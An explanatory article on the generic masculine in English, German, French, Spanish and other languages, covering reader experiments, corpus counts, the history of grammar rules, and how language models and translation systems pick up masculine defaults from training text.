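# The Generic Masculine in Text Corpora and in the Language Technologies Trained on Them

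## What the generic masculine is and how software learns from text

The generic masculine is the use of a masculine word for a group that includes both women and men, or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. In "The reader may skip this chapter if he wishes", for example, "he" means any reader. Many languages have this convention, and grammars and style guides long taught it as the correct choice. In the specific masculine, the same word refers to one or more people the writer knows to be male, as in "My uncle said he would come". Critics have argued since the 1970s that the generic use leaves women out, while its defenders regard it as neutral. The argument has since reached computer science, because language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and translation systems learn from text that people wrote under the convention.

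In French, German and Spanish the convention extends beyond the pronoun, since most role nouns, the nouns that name people by what they do or are ("teacher", "citizen"), have a masculine and a feminine form. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025), a study of how chatbots write French, gives the example "Les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier" (the students took part in the workshop), where the masculine plural covers a mixed group. In a sentence that begins with "Cet étudiant" (this student), the noun refers to one particular male student. Spanish *los profesores* can mean a school's whole teaching staff or only the men on it, while *las profesoras* are always women. In German, people traditionally write *der Arzt* (the doctor) when they mean any doctor, and also when they mean a particular male doctor.

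The word "generic" describes how the writer uses the form, but in most experiments readers have thought of men first. The label is contested for this reason. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch* that German linguists who doubt that the form is neutral often put "so-called" in front of the label.

### The same form for both uses

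The generic and the specific masculine look and sound the same. Schmitz, Schneider and Esser (2023), in *No genericity in sight*, show this with the German word *Professor*, which can refer to Michael Rosenberger, a professor of moral theology, or to whichever professor a university might appoint next. The singular and plural of *Lehrer* (teacher) are also identical, so the written word can mean one male teacher, one teacher of either gender, several male teachers, or several teachers of either gender. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, discuss a sentence that uses both senses and that French speakers have trouble with. In it, a teacher has a class of 34 *étudiants* but adds that just seven are *étudiants*, meaning that the other 27 are women.

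Unlike masculine forms, feminine forms such as the French *étudiantes* normally refer only to women. German does have a generic feminine, used mostly as a deliberate gesture, but Müller-Spitzer's group found no case that its annotators agreed on in either of two separate samples of German press text.

The reader has to work out from context whether a masculine noun is generic or refers only to men, which is sometimes easy. If a panel consists of three *Wissenschaftler* and one *Wissenschaftlerin* (the ending -*in* makes a German noun feminine), the three are men. *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) examines a magazine article in which the masculine plural *Psychologen* stands directly before the names Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman, so it can only be generic. One training example for the 2025 study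 was a report that police had arrested two suspected *Terroristen*. The noun looks generic, or at least undecided, until a later sentence mentions that the two are brothers. Both studies had people annotate whole texts because an isolated sentence can mislead.

In many cases, the text never shows whether a masculine form is generic. The annotators of the 2025 study had the most doubt about singular nouns with an indefinite article, such as *ein Teilnehmer* (a participant) or *ein Chef* (a boss), and could mark such cases as uncertain. *INCLUSIFY* (2022), a paper on software for rewriting German in inclusive wording, says that only context can settle the matter, "if at all". English has the same problem with pronouns. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) told its annotators not to treat a person as male merely because of a noun like "sportsmen", but gave no special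 guidance for "he" in legal phrasing such as "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with", where it is hard to tell whether the pronoun means one man or judges in general.

Counting masculine forms does not show how many of them are generic. Müller-Spitzer's 2025 study classified 6,195 occurrences of 21 German nouns by hand. *Mitarbeiter* (employee) and *Präsident* (president) were each masculine in 87% of cases, but 90% of the masculine forms of *Mitarbeiter* were generic, compared with 3% of those of *Präsident*. A program that counted only masculine endings would find no difference between the two words. The two annotators agreed on 91.5% of their labels, which suggests that trained people with the full text can usually tell the two uses apart, at least in news and magazine prose from 2006 to 2020. A program also cannot assume that one use is far more common than the other.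 In the 2024 sample, 25% of all nouns for people were generic masculines and 23% were specific ones, and 116 of the 261 texts contained both.

### Three types of language

Writers face this choice more often in some languages than in others. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) distinguishes three types of language.

In a grammatical-gender language, such as German, Spanish or French, every noun has a gender, including nouns for things. In Spanish, the word for table (*la mesa*) is feminine and the word for desk (*el despacho*) is masculine. Related words agree with the noun, so the generic masculine can appear in nouns, articles, adjectives and pronouns. *GeNRe* (2025), a paper on a system that rewrites French in neutral terms, adds past participles. One generic noun may require several other masculine words, but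 the number varies. German articles and most German adjectives have a single plural form for all genders, so in *alle Wähler* (all voters) only the noun is masculine.

In a natural-gender language, such as English or Swedish, most nouns for people are neutral ("neighbor", "student") and gender appears in the pronouns. The generic masculine in these languages is mainly the use of "he", along with compounds like "chairman" and "policemen". Dutch falls between natural-gender and grammatical-gender languages. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) sorts languages into five groups rather than three and puts Dutch and Norwegian in a group of their own, because their nouns have grammatical gender but most role nouns have no separate feminine form. The Dutch generic masculine is therefore easiest to spot in pronouns. *The processing of the Dutch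 masculine generic zijn ‘his’ across stereotype contexts* cites a newspaper headline about what every postal worker should ask himself, which uses *hij* (he) for the whole profession.

Genderless languages, such as Turkish, Finnish and Basque, do not distinguish "he" from "she". Turkish uses *o* for both and Finnish uses *hän*, so a generic "he" cannot arise. A few traces of the generic masculine remain in the vocabulary. Turkish *adam* means both "man" and "human being", and a Finnish lawyer of any gender is a *lakimies*, literally a "law-man". Gygax and colleagues class Basque as genderless with a few traces of grammatical gender, because some of its suffixes and some adjective or verb forms are gendered. Readers can still picture men when the pronoun is neutral. According to *Beyond She and He*, readers of Finnish and Turkish texts also mostly chose pictures of men. But the written text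 contains no masculine form to count, and a translator into German or English often has to supply a gender that the original lacks.

### Stereotypes and unequal mention

Two other patterns put gendered words into texts, and people often confuse them with the generic masculine. An occupational stereotype ties a job to one gender, as in "the nurse ... she". Unequal mention means that more men than women appear in texts.

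The generic masculine can conflict with gender stereotypes. Many people associate nursing with women, yet the French masculine plural *infirmiers* can refer to a group of male and female nurses, as *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* notes. A French writer who follows the convention will use a masculine form where an English writer, guided by the stereotype, may use "she".

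Texts can mention men and women unequally without any grammatical rule causing it. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues' 2024 sample contained reports from dpa, Germany's biggest news agency, and articles from three magazines. Where the text made a person's gender recognizable, 80% of the references in the agency reports were to men and 19% to women. In the magazines, 45% were to men and 53% to women, largely because one of the three is the women's magazine *Brigitte*. The grammar and the period were the same for all four sources, so the gap most likely comes from their topics and audiences. A large number of masculine forms in a collection of text is therefore weak evidence about the generic masculine until someone separates the generic uses from those that refer to men.

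### How software learns from text

Such a collection is called a corpus (plural "corpora"), whether linguists study it or engineers train a program on it. Its size is measured in tokens. Linguists count each occurrence of a word as a token, so "he said he would" has four tokens, two of which are "he". The 261 texts of the German sample contain 93,533 tokens, excluding punctuation. Corpora for large language models run to trillions of tokens, but there a token may be a whole word or a piece of one, and a long form like *Wissenschaftlerinnen* is usually split into several tokens.

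Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from such a corpus. The software takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token it has available, the probability that this token comes next, called the next-word probability. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this over the entire corpus. In an invented example, the corpus continues openings like "The reader may skip this chapter if" with "he" six times in ten, "they" three times and "she" once. A model that fits the corpus well will assign probabilities close to those proportions.

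Ordinary text does not mark which uses of "he" are generic. Training does not require a model to distinguish them from male-specific uses either, because it rewards predicting the correct next token, and "he" is correct in both cases. The surrounding words contain clues, such as a first name or a later *Brüder*, which a model can use much as an annotator does. Where the text leaves the question open, the model cannot learn the answer from the data.

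The software represents each word as a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts in the corpus get similar lists. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) explains that embeddings are built mainly from counts of which words occur together, and these counts reflect grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, masculine singular nouns tend to follow *el* and feminine ones *la*. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) observes that embeddings in many languages with grammatical gender encode it from this kind of evidence alone. This happens even with nouns for objects such as tables and desks, so a masculine component in the embedding of a Spanish noun does not by itself show anything about men.

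Schmitz and colleagues compared such lists of numbers for the generic masculine, the specific masculine and the feminine of German nouns that refer to people. They found the generic masculine much closer to the specific masculine than to the feminine. This fits what the experiments on readers suggest, but it reflects associations that a learning procedure extracted from language data and does not measure anybody's understanding.

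After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training then trains it further on much smaller datasets, such as example requests with good answers or ratings of the model's own answers. At this stage developers influence which forms the model prefers, intentionally or not, because the example answers contain masculine, paired or neutral forms. Doyen and Todirascu used several French collections of requests and answers in their experiments, including one of 11,773 pairs written by people and one of 55,184 pairs generated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

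Translation systems have traditionally learned from parallel corpora, which consist of sentences paired with their translations. An English sentence about "the teachers" might be paired with a Spanish one about *los profesores*. The translator may have known that the staff was mixed and followed the convention of using the masculine, may have known that all of them were men, or may not have known their gender. The pair looks the same in each case, so the system can learn from it only that "teachers" goes with *profesores*.

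People write text, much of it following the generic masculine convention, and some of that text survives in books, newspapers and web pages. Researchers and companies gather part of it into a corpus, and training a model on the corpus turns its regularities into probabilities. When a request or a source sentence leaves gender open, the model may produce a masculine form, called a masculine default. If the gender distribution in its output is more lopsided than that of the corpus, the model has amplified the imbalance. Each step needs its own evidence, because a corpus may contain many uses of "he" because its texts are mostly about men, and a model's preference for masculine forms may come from post-training rather than from the older written record.

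Doyen and Todirascu name three routes by which a model's output could spread a masculine bias: people read machine-written text online, they talk with chatbots directly, and developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. The third route creates a feedback loop, because one system's output, with its share of masculine forms, becomes part of the next system's corpus.

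## Whether readers take the generic masculine as neutral

Linguists who defend the generic masculine call it the unmarked gender. A marked word carries an extra piece of meaning that its unmarked counterpart leaves open. English "lioness" always means a female, while "lion" can mean an animal of either sex. On this view, the ending *-in* in German *Lehrerin* adds "female" to *Lehrer*, which by itself only means someone who teaches. Universität Würzburg's *Mitgemeint gleich mitgedacht?* (2024), a press release about two experiments, illustrates the position with a group of 99 women professors and one man, for which *die Professoren* is grammatically correct. The defenders argue that anyone who objects has mistaken the gender of a noun for the sex of a person. The linguist Antonio Fábregas goes further for Spanish, analyzing feminine as the only real gender value and what grammars call masculine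 as the absence of one.

Critics of the generic masculine accept that the rule allows *los candidatos* to include women, but say that readers picture men anyway. Many defenders deny this. *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025), an experiment on how Spanish speakers picture job applicants, lists Spain's language academy and the linguists Bosque, Escandell-Vidal and Mendívil Giró among those who hold that the generic reading is widespread and easy to reach. It adds that they rarely cite experiments in support.

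The grammatical claim and the critics' claim can both be true. A masculine noun may carry no grammatical information about sex and still bring men to mind, because it is also the ordinary word for men. Floris and Borgna (2026) argue in *Effetti cognitivi del genere grammaticale* that a form unmarked in the grammar need not be neutral in the mind. In their experiment with Italian secondary-school students, the wording of a scenario changed how readily the students thought of women. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether readers take the form as neutral, and psychologists have run many.

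### Sentence judgments in English, French and German

Much of the later work builds on a 2008 experiment by Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*. Students read pairs of sentences in their own language. The first introduced a group with a plural role noun, as in "The spies came out of the meeting room". The second mentioned some men or some women in the group, as in "It was obvious that one of the women was really angry". The students decided whether the second was a sensible continuation of the first. In French and German the role nouns were masculine, so anyone who applied the generic rule should have accepted women as readily as men.

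The team also needed to separate the effect of grammar from that of stereotype. *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) explains that they chose 36 nouns from a list of 126 for which people in all three languages had estimated the share of men. Twelve were stereotypically male, such as engineers, twelve stereotypically female, such as beauticians, and twelve neutral, such as neighbours. German respondents estimated that 78% of engineers and 11% of beauticians were men.

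In English, readers accepted a continuation more often when the sex it mentioned matched the stereotype of the role, and they accepted men and women equally often after neutral nouns. In French and German, readers accepted men more often than women whether the noun was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and by about as much for beauticians as for engineers. *Can grammar be sexist?* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that the French and German readers were also slower to accept a sentence about women.

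English served as the control because its nouns had no masculine form, and the contrast suggests that grammar is the cause. The evidence is indirect, however, because different people read each language. The German readers were all women, but that probably did not produce the male bias, since women tend to think of women somewhat more often than men do.

Gabriel and Gygax's repeat of the experiment in Norwegian complicates the explanation. Over about thirty years, Norwegian had largely given up its feminine role nouns, and the old masculine had become the common form for everyone. The Norwegian students, all born after the change of policy, followed the gender stereotype when a noun had one but tended to read nouns without one as male. Gabriel and Gygax described this remaining tendency as an "aftertaste" of the old system, although a general habit of thinking of men first would produce the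 same result.

Knowing that "his" can be neutral does not guarantee that people read it that way. Gygax and colleagues cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Janet Hyde, in which 84% of American college students knew this rule. When Hyde asked them to write a story from a prompt such as "When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited", only 21% of the stories were about a female character. Gygax and colleagues compare this with the 50% that a neutral reading should give, which assumes that people invent girls as often as boys when the wording is neutral.

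### Brain responses and reminders

Readers asked for a judgment have a second or more to reflect, but electrodes on the scalp record their response to a word within a fraction of a second. Misersky, Majid and Snijders (2019), in *Grammatical Gender in German Influences How Role Nouns Are Interpreted*, had 20 people read German sentences in which a masculine or feminine plural introduced a group and the text then referred to its members as men or as women. German grammar allows the text to call the members women after a masculine noun, but not men after a feminine one. Women after a masculine noun and men after a feminine noun nevertheless both produced a P600, a positive shift in voltage 500 to 800 milliseconds after a word that researchers associate with trouble fitting the word into its sentence. Only men after a feminine noun also produced an earlier shift, between 300 and 500 milliseconds.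 Readers thus had some difficulty with women after a masculine noun, but they seem to have detected the grammatical clash sooner.

*Early ERP indices of gender-biased processing elicited by generic masculine role nouns* (Glim, Körner and colleagues, 2023) compared the generic masculine with the pair form, which names women and men separately. Early brain responses favoured men after the masculine and women after the pair form, so neither wording was balanced at this stage. Studies using other methods have mostly found the same male bias after the masculine. *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (Körner, Glim and Rummer, 2024) lists a series of experiments in which people reacted faster and more accurately to male examples after reading the generic masculine, and only one exception.

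If readers forget that the form can include women, a reminder should help. Patrick Rothermund and Fritz Strack, psychologists in Würzburg, tested this in 2024 with two experiments of 200 German speakers each. They used pairs of sentences like those of the 2008 study and asked participants to decide as fast as possible. In one experiment, some participants read a first sentence in which the newsreaders wore smart "suits and dresses", which hinted that the group was mixed, while others read that the newsreaders wore smart clothes. The male bias appeared after the plain version and disappeared after the hint. In the other experiment, participants learned at the start that a circumflex after a noun (*Nachrichtensprecher^*) meant that the writer intended all genders, but the bias remained.

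A concrete detail was therefore enough, but explicit knowledge of the writer's intention was not. The detail may not have made the masculine itself neutral, since "dresses" may have brought women to mind directly, regardless of how readers interpreted the noun.

### How large the effect is

*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimate of the effect's size. Twelve laboratories repeated a 2001 German experiment that had only 90 participants. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected usable answers from 2,697 people. Participants, who believed the survey was about media knowledge, were asked to name up to three celebrities in each of several categories, such as politicians, singers and athletes. The researchers varied only the wording of the request and counted the women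 named. The request used the masculine (*Politiker*), a pair (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*), a capital letter inside the word (*PolitikerInnen*), an asterisk (*Politiker\*innen*) or a neutral phrase such as "persons in the domain of politics".

People could name up to twelve women across the four original categories. On average, they named 2.5 after the masculine, 3.6 after the word pair and 5.5 after the capital-letter form. The team expresses such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Comparing the masculine with the two alternatives combined gave a *d* of 0.84. The capital-letter form inflates this figure because 40 of the 473 people who saw it named only women, and most of them said they thought they had been asked for women. The comparison with the word pair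 alone gives a more useful estimate, a *d* of 0.51.

Even that figure combines two possible effects, since the masculine may make readers think of fewer women and the pair may make them think of more. Compared with people who saw the masculine, those who saw the neutral wording named about 19% more women and those who saw the pair named about 41% more. Roughly half of the gap between the masculine and the pair therefore comes from the masculine and half from the pair. The difference between the masculine and the neutral wording was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded 127 people who had thought the request was only for men or only for women. Among those who saw the masculine, 12% named no woman.

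The masculine thus seems to have little effect on most people in this task and a large effect on a minority who take it literally. The neutral wording did not lead participants to name equal numbers of women and men either. Male participants named on average 0.15 women among three athletes after the neutral phrase and 0.16 after the masculine. Participants also believed men were more present than women in every category except singers, where they saw rough equality. Political orientation did not reliably change the effect of wording, although the study was too small to rule out such differences.

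Spanish results point in the same direction. In *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?*, 837 people read an applicant's profile and chose a picture of a woman or a man to match. They chose women least often after masculine forms and most often after the new ending *-e* (*les candidates*). After the masculine, male participants chose men significantly more often than female participants did. Participants with positive attitudes to feminism or gender-fair language tended to choose more men after the masculine and more women after the alternatives. Readers who expect writers to mention women explicitly may take a masculine form on its own to exclude them.

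### Evidence for inclusive readings

Many experiments offer only two answers, which works against the generic reading because participants who understand *die Besucher* (the visitors) as a mixed group cannot say so. In De Backer and De Cuypere (2012), 64 German-speaking linguistics students could also choose "male and/or female". They chose this inclusive reading 96.7% of the time for plural masculines, but chose "male" 83.2% of the time for singular ones. The plural result is the strongest in favour of those who defend the generic masculine, but it comes from linguistics students answering a direct question about gender. It shows that they knew the rule and accepted it for plurals, but not what came to mind while they read.

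Bröder and Rosar (2025), in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, object that most experiments use masculines that refer to particular people. "A jogger found a body in the woods" is about one individual, who must have a sex. "A jogger burns the energy of a Big Mac in about 50 minutes" is about joggers in general, whose sex is irrelevant. A male bias in sentences like the first is unsurprising and shows little about the convention in general statements. However, some studies with general statements have also found the bias. In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment, readers took longer over "these women" than over "these men" after general sentences about groups such as tenants.

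Bröder and Rosar tested only general statements. Their 53 German speakers, aged 35 to 62, thought they were taking part in a survey about naming trends. They read sentences such as "A writer does not find it easy to make a name for himself" and then filled two gaps in the next sentence with first names, so they could name both a man and a woman. Of the 1,243 names they gave for twelve main nouns, 61.7% were male.

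The stereotype mattered most. The next table shows, for each noun, the share of female names and the share of women that 70 students estimated in an earlier rating study.

| German noun | Estimated share of women | Female names in Bröder and Rosar |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Programmierer* (programmer) | 20% | 12.5% |
| *Fußballspieler* (footballer) | 30% | 0% |
| *Motorradfahrer* (motorcyclist) | 30% | 30.1% |
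| *Weinkenner* (wine connoisseur) | 40% | 27.6% |
| *Jogger* (jogger) | 48% | 49.5% |
| *Schriftsteller* (writer) | 49% | 32.0% |
| *Hundehalter* (dog owner) | 50% | 43.8% |
| *Psychiater* (psychiatrist) | 51% | 37.7% |
| *Katzenbesitzer* (cat owner) | 66% | 60.4% |
| *Schokoladenliebhaber* (chocolate lover) | 67% | 52.9% |
| *Friseur* (hairdresser) | 78% | 54.9% |
| *Kindergärtner* (kindergarten teacher) | 82% | 58.3% |

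These figures count against the claim that a masculine noun always makes people think of men. After *Katzenbesitzer* and *Kindergärtner*, people named more women than men, which the 2008 experiment gave no reason to expect. But for ten of the twelve nouns, the share of female names is lower than the estimated share of women, and the gap is widest for footballers, kindergarten teachers and hairdressers. The comparison is rough because the raters were mostly women and judged only plurals. A test across all twelve nouns found no significant difference.

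Bröder and Rosar estimated each influence while holding the others constant. By their coefficients, each ten-point increase in the estimated share of women in a role multiplied the odds of a female name by about 1.5. The odds were 1.9 times as high for roles outside work, such as dog owner, as for occupations, and 1.4 times as high when the participant was a woman. Overall, the share of male names did not differ significantly between the singular (62.4%) and the plural (61.0%). It did differ in the first gap, where 72.5% of names were male after a singular and 65.7% after a plural. Participants gave more female names in the second gap than in the first, so some understood the noun inclusively but still named a man first.

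The study is small, and its analysis treats the names as independent although each participant supplied many of them, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. It also did not test the same nouns in a paired or neutral form, so it cannot show how much of the lean toward male names comes from the masculine form. World knowledge clearly played a part, since many participants gave footballers the first names of stars, such as Lionel and Cristiano. Context can also outweigh the noun. In a trial run, 77.1% of the names given to moviegoers who talked during the film were male, although the raters had estimated that 49% of spectators were men.

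Several other results are weaker than critics of the generic masculine would expect. A Mexican experiment with 36 students found a male bias for stereotypically male nouns such as firefighters, but none for neutral or stereotypically female ones. Two surveys of Spanish students ten years apart suggested that the masculine had lost its strong male bias by 2005, although the students answered at home and had time to think.

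*Processing generic masculine forms in typologically different languages*, by Chromý, Preininger and colleagues, challenges the view that readers take the generic masculine to mean only men. Participants read sentences phrase by phrase. In one, a hospital's most popular physicians were named as either "Martina and Samuel" or "Edward and Samuel". If readers had pictured only men, Martina should have slowed them down. In preliminary data from 164 Czech, 151 German and 94 English speakers, neither the names nor the stereotype significantly affected reading times. The data also supported neither of the team's two rival predictions. One was that Czech might tie its masculine more closely to men because it marks gender on more kinds of words than German does. The other was that a bare masculine might look deliberate in German because the language has familiar inclusive alternatives. The lack of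 significant effects in preliminary data does not prove that there is no effect, but it suggests that any delay in this kind of reading is small.

### Laboratory tasks and everyday reading

The method affects the result. In the Dutch study of *zijn* (his) that the headline about postal workers comes from, eye-tracking showed a male bias only among men, and only in contexts without a gender stereotype. When 80 people judged whether the same sentences made sense, no bias appeared. A task that asks whether "one of the women" fits also directs attention to sex, which a newspaper reader may never consider. A reader who takes longer to accept women still accepts them, so the delay is evidence of extra effort rather than of a belief that the group was all male.

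Isolated sentences also lack most of the context that ordinary readers use. In the German press study by Müller-Spitzer and colleagues, the two annotators had whole articles in front of them and usually agreed on whether a masculine was generic. Rothermund and Strack's "suits and dresses" is a smaller contextual cue of the same kind. Real articles do not always provide such cues, and experiments on single sentences cannot show how often readers who first picture men still do so at the end of a page. Effects on reading can fade quickly. Gygax and colleagues describe a French experiment in which unfamiliar forms such as *mécanicien-ne* slowed readers at the first encounter, but readers soon returned to their normal pace.

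The celebrity task comes closer to ordinary life, since people do have to think of names when they suggest a speaker or a colleague for promotion. But it only measures who comes to mind, and showing an effect on decisions would take separate evidence. One French experiment that Gygax and colleagues describe looked for an effect beyond who comes to mind. In it, 14- and 15-year-olds read job descriptions with either masculine titles or titles that named both genders, and rated their own ability to train for the jobs. Both girls and boys were more confident after reading the titles that named both genders. Girls feeling left out by the masculine would not explain the boys' ratings.

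## How the generic masculine entered the written record

English had a gender-neutral singular pronoun long before grammarians told writers to use "he". Dennis Baron, a historian of English usage, traces singular "they" to 1375, when it appears in the romance *William and the Werewolf*. Bodine (1975), in *Androcentrism in prescriptive grammar*, showed that it was widely used and accepted before grammarians objected to it, and The American Scholar's *The Grammarian Was a He* names Jonathan Swift and Jane Austen among the writers who used it. Generic "he" and "he or she" were also in use, and Earp (2012), in *The Extinction of Masculine Generics*, points to "man" for "human being" in the Bible, *Hamlet* and the American Declaration of Independence. The grammarians took one of several existing pronoun forms, generic "he", and declared it the only correct one.

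### The rule in grammars and in law

Latin schoolbooks had long taught that the masculine was the "worthier" gender, and English grammarians adopted the idea. John Kirby's *A New English Grammar* (1746) includes a rule that the masculine stands for both sexes after a general word, as in "any person who knows what he says". A woman, Ann Fisher, who ran a school in Newcastle, published the same rule at about the same time. Lindley Murray's *English Grammar* (1795), a standard schoolbook for decades, treated "their" after "any one" as an error because "any one" is singular.

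Bodine argues that "they" disagrees with "any one" in number and "he" disagrees with it in gender, but the grammarians objected only to "they." She concludes that their motive was social.

It is less certain how far the rule changed what people wrote. According to *Gender-specific and gender-neutral language trends in the AP Stylebook* (James and Rawlins, 2024), recent corpus studies suggest that usage shaped the manuals more than the reverse. Bodine herself stresses that people kept saying "they" through two and a half centuries of official disapproval. The rule was most likely to affect prose that passed through schoolteachers, editors and printers, which is also the prose that libraries keep. Old books therefore probably use the generic "he" more often than people did in speech at the time.

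The British Parliament gave the convention legal force in 1850, in an act meant to shorten the language of statutes. The act provided that masculine words include females unless a law expressly says otherwise. The Reform Act of 1867 extended the vote to every "man" who met certain conditions, and women in Manchester claimed it under the 1850 rule. In *Chorlton v Lings* (1868), however, the judges decided that "man" in the voting law did not include women. The current Interpretation Act, from 1978, keeps the rule and also provides that feminine words in a statute include men.

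American schools were slow to drop the rule. Earp recalls that his middle school still taught generic "he" in the late 1990s.

### Reform from the 1970s

Bodine predicted in 1975 that feminist opposition would change the English pronoun, because "they" had never left the spoken language and several European languages had already changed their words for "you" for social reasons. Two years later the American Psychological Association published guidelines for non-sexist language in its journals. Allen explains that the guidelines were based on evidence that "he" influences how readers understand a text.

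The reformers did not agree on a replacement. Paterson (2020), in *Non-sexist Language Policy and the Rise (and Fall?) of Combined Pronouns*, lists the options as generic "she", singular "they" and combined forms such as "he or she". The combined forms were meant to make women visible, which "they" does not do, but critics found them clumsy, and such forms leave out people who are neither "he" nor "she". Some people objected to singular "they" on grammatical grounds. A contributor to *Solving the Great Pronoun Debate* (1985), published by the American feminist magazine *Ms.*, admitted to having once agreed with a columnist who called it "grammatically repulsive".

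Paterson found that most 21st-century grammar books that discuss the question recommend combined pronouns. United Nations guidelines from 2018 suggest "he or she" when a writer wants to make both women and men visible. The stylebook of the Associated Press, the American news agency, accepted singular "they" in 2017, but only in limited cases and with rewording preferred. *Shifting social norms as a driving force for linguistic change* (2024), a study of language disputes in the German parliament, reports that some academic style guides now go further, encouraging singular "they" and asking authors to avoid generic "he". Others allow "they" but recommend rephrasing the sentence.

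### What the counts show

The decline is hard to measure because a text search cannot distinguish a generic "he" from one that refers to a particular man, as Earp notes. Counts of "they" have a similar problem. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) distinguishes the plural, the generic singular ("any expert worth their salt") and the specific singular, which refers to one particular person whose gender is unknown or non-binary. Researchers have therefore either counted all gendered pronouns, which also reflects how unequally men and women are mentioned, or counted a few expressions that are always generic.

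Twenge, Campbell and Gentile (2012), in *Male and Female Pronoun Use in U.S. Books Reflects Women's Status, 1900–2008*, took the first route with 1,182,400 American books that Google had scanned. For each year, they divided the count of all forms of "he" by the count of all forms of "she". The ratio stayed near 3.5 from 1900 to 1945, climbed to 4.5 by the mid-1960s and then dropped to about 2 by the 2000s. It was lower in years when women earned a larger share of law degrees and married later, with a correlation of −0.91 in both cases. However, any two series that move steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly, and Twenge and colleagues state that their data cannot show causation.

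They say a high ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns could reflect books with fewer female characters and topics, or writers who use "he" for everyone. Their figures suggest that the first explanation matters more. Between 1946 and 1967 the ratio rose even though "he" and its forms became rarer, because "she" and its forms declined faster. If generic "he" had been spreading, the masculine count would have risen. After 1968 the feminine count climbed almost every year. Replacing generic "he" with "they" adds no "she", so the climb must come from more writing about women, from "he or she", or from generic "she".

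The flat ratio before 1945 surprised Twenge and colleagues, who had expected it to fall as women's status rose. Fiction may be part of the reason. *Gendered Pronouns in Early 20th Century Fiction* (2026), an essay on a new corpus of novels, starts from a 2018 finding by Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee that men increasingly dominated English-language fiction in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

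British evidence separates the two causes more directly. Baker's *Will Ms ever be as frequent as Mr?* compared matched corpora of about a million words each from 1931, 1961, 1991 and 2006, and found that the gap between male and female pronouns also narrowed in Britain. According to The Society Pages (2010), a sociology site, Baker attributes the remaining gap partly to generic use but mainly to writers discussing men more than women.

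Newspapers show a slower version of the same trend. In *Content analysis of 150 years of British periodicals*, Lansdall-Welfare, Sudhahar and colleagues (2017) analysed 28.6 billion words from 120 regional and local papers published between 1800 and 1950. "She" gained slowly on "he" over the whole period, and "women" gained on "men" most sharply during the two world wars. They treat these words as a sign of how many men and women were in the news, which is too simple for "he" because some of those pronouns referred to nobody in particular. Counting named people avoids this problem. In *Gender Gaps and Stereotypes in the Long Run*, de Courson, Richard and Bastin counted them in 3.2 million articles from the French newspaper *Le Monde* and found that men's share of mentions fell from 94% in 1944 to 74% in 2024. Most of the imbalance in such a newspaper would remain even if it never used the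 generic masculine.

Earp searched JSTOR, an archive of over a thousand scholarly journals, and *The New York Times* for expressions that can only be generic, and counted the articles that contained them.

| Expression | Archive | 1970–71 | 1980–81 | 1990–91 | 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "mankind" | JSTOR | 3,149 | 2,862 | 2,469 | 1,929 |
| "humankind" | JSTOR | 63 | 440 | 998 | 1,192 |
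| "he or she" | JSTOR | 340 | 2,811 | 4,176 | 4,062 |
| "mankind" | *New York Times* | 461 | 252 | 169 | 159 |
| "humankind" | *New York Times* | 6 | 26 | 51 | 76 |
| "he or she" | *New York Times* | 43 | 306 | 330 | 346 |

"He or she" made about two thirds of its gain in the journals, and almost nine tenths in the newspaper, within the first ten years. "Mankind" declined more gradually and still appeared in more articles than "humankind" in 2000. Earp did not adjust these article counts for the size of the archives, although he judged informally that new and discontinued journals roughly cancelled each other out.

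Neither archive shows how often writers replaced generic "he". The best evidence comes from a 1990 study by Miriam Meyers, in which adult students in Minnesota described "the educated person". Among those who kept to one pronoun, 34% used generic "he", 32% singular "they", 22% a combined pronoun like "he or she", 8% "one" and 4% generic "she". Earp gave a similar task to 64 acquaintances in 2008, most of them Yale students, and thought that their choices might be even less sexist, but the group was too small and particular to represent writers in general. Paterson found that combined pronouns remain rare in published British and American prose despite decades of endorsement.

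### German, French and Spanish

German, French and Spanish had no comparable shift away from the generic masculine. It is still ordinary usage in all three, although in German it has become less common in forms of address, job titles and legal texts. Avoiding it is also harder in these languages, because the writer has to change nouns and the words that agree with them, not just a pronoun.

German linguists disagree about how old the convention is. One view is that masculine nouns acquired a generic reading only in modern times, when women entered occupations previously reserved for men. Trutkowski and Weiß, in *Zeugen gesucht!*, argue that it goes back to Old High German, the language of the early Middle Ages. They avoid occupational titles, since a medieval text about bakers or judges may mean only men because women could not do the job. They look at words such as *Gast* (guest), *Nachbar*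 (neighbour) and *Sünder* (sinner), which have always applied to women as well as men, and present numerous old examples in which such nouns do not indicate sex.

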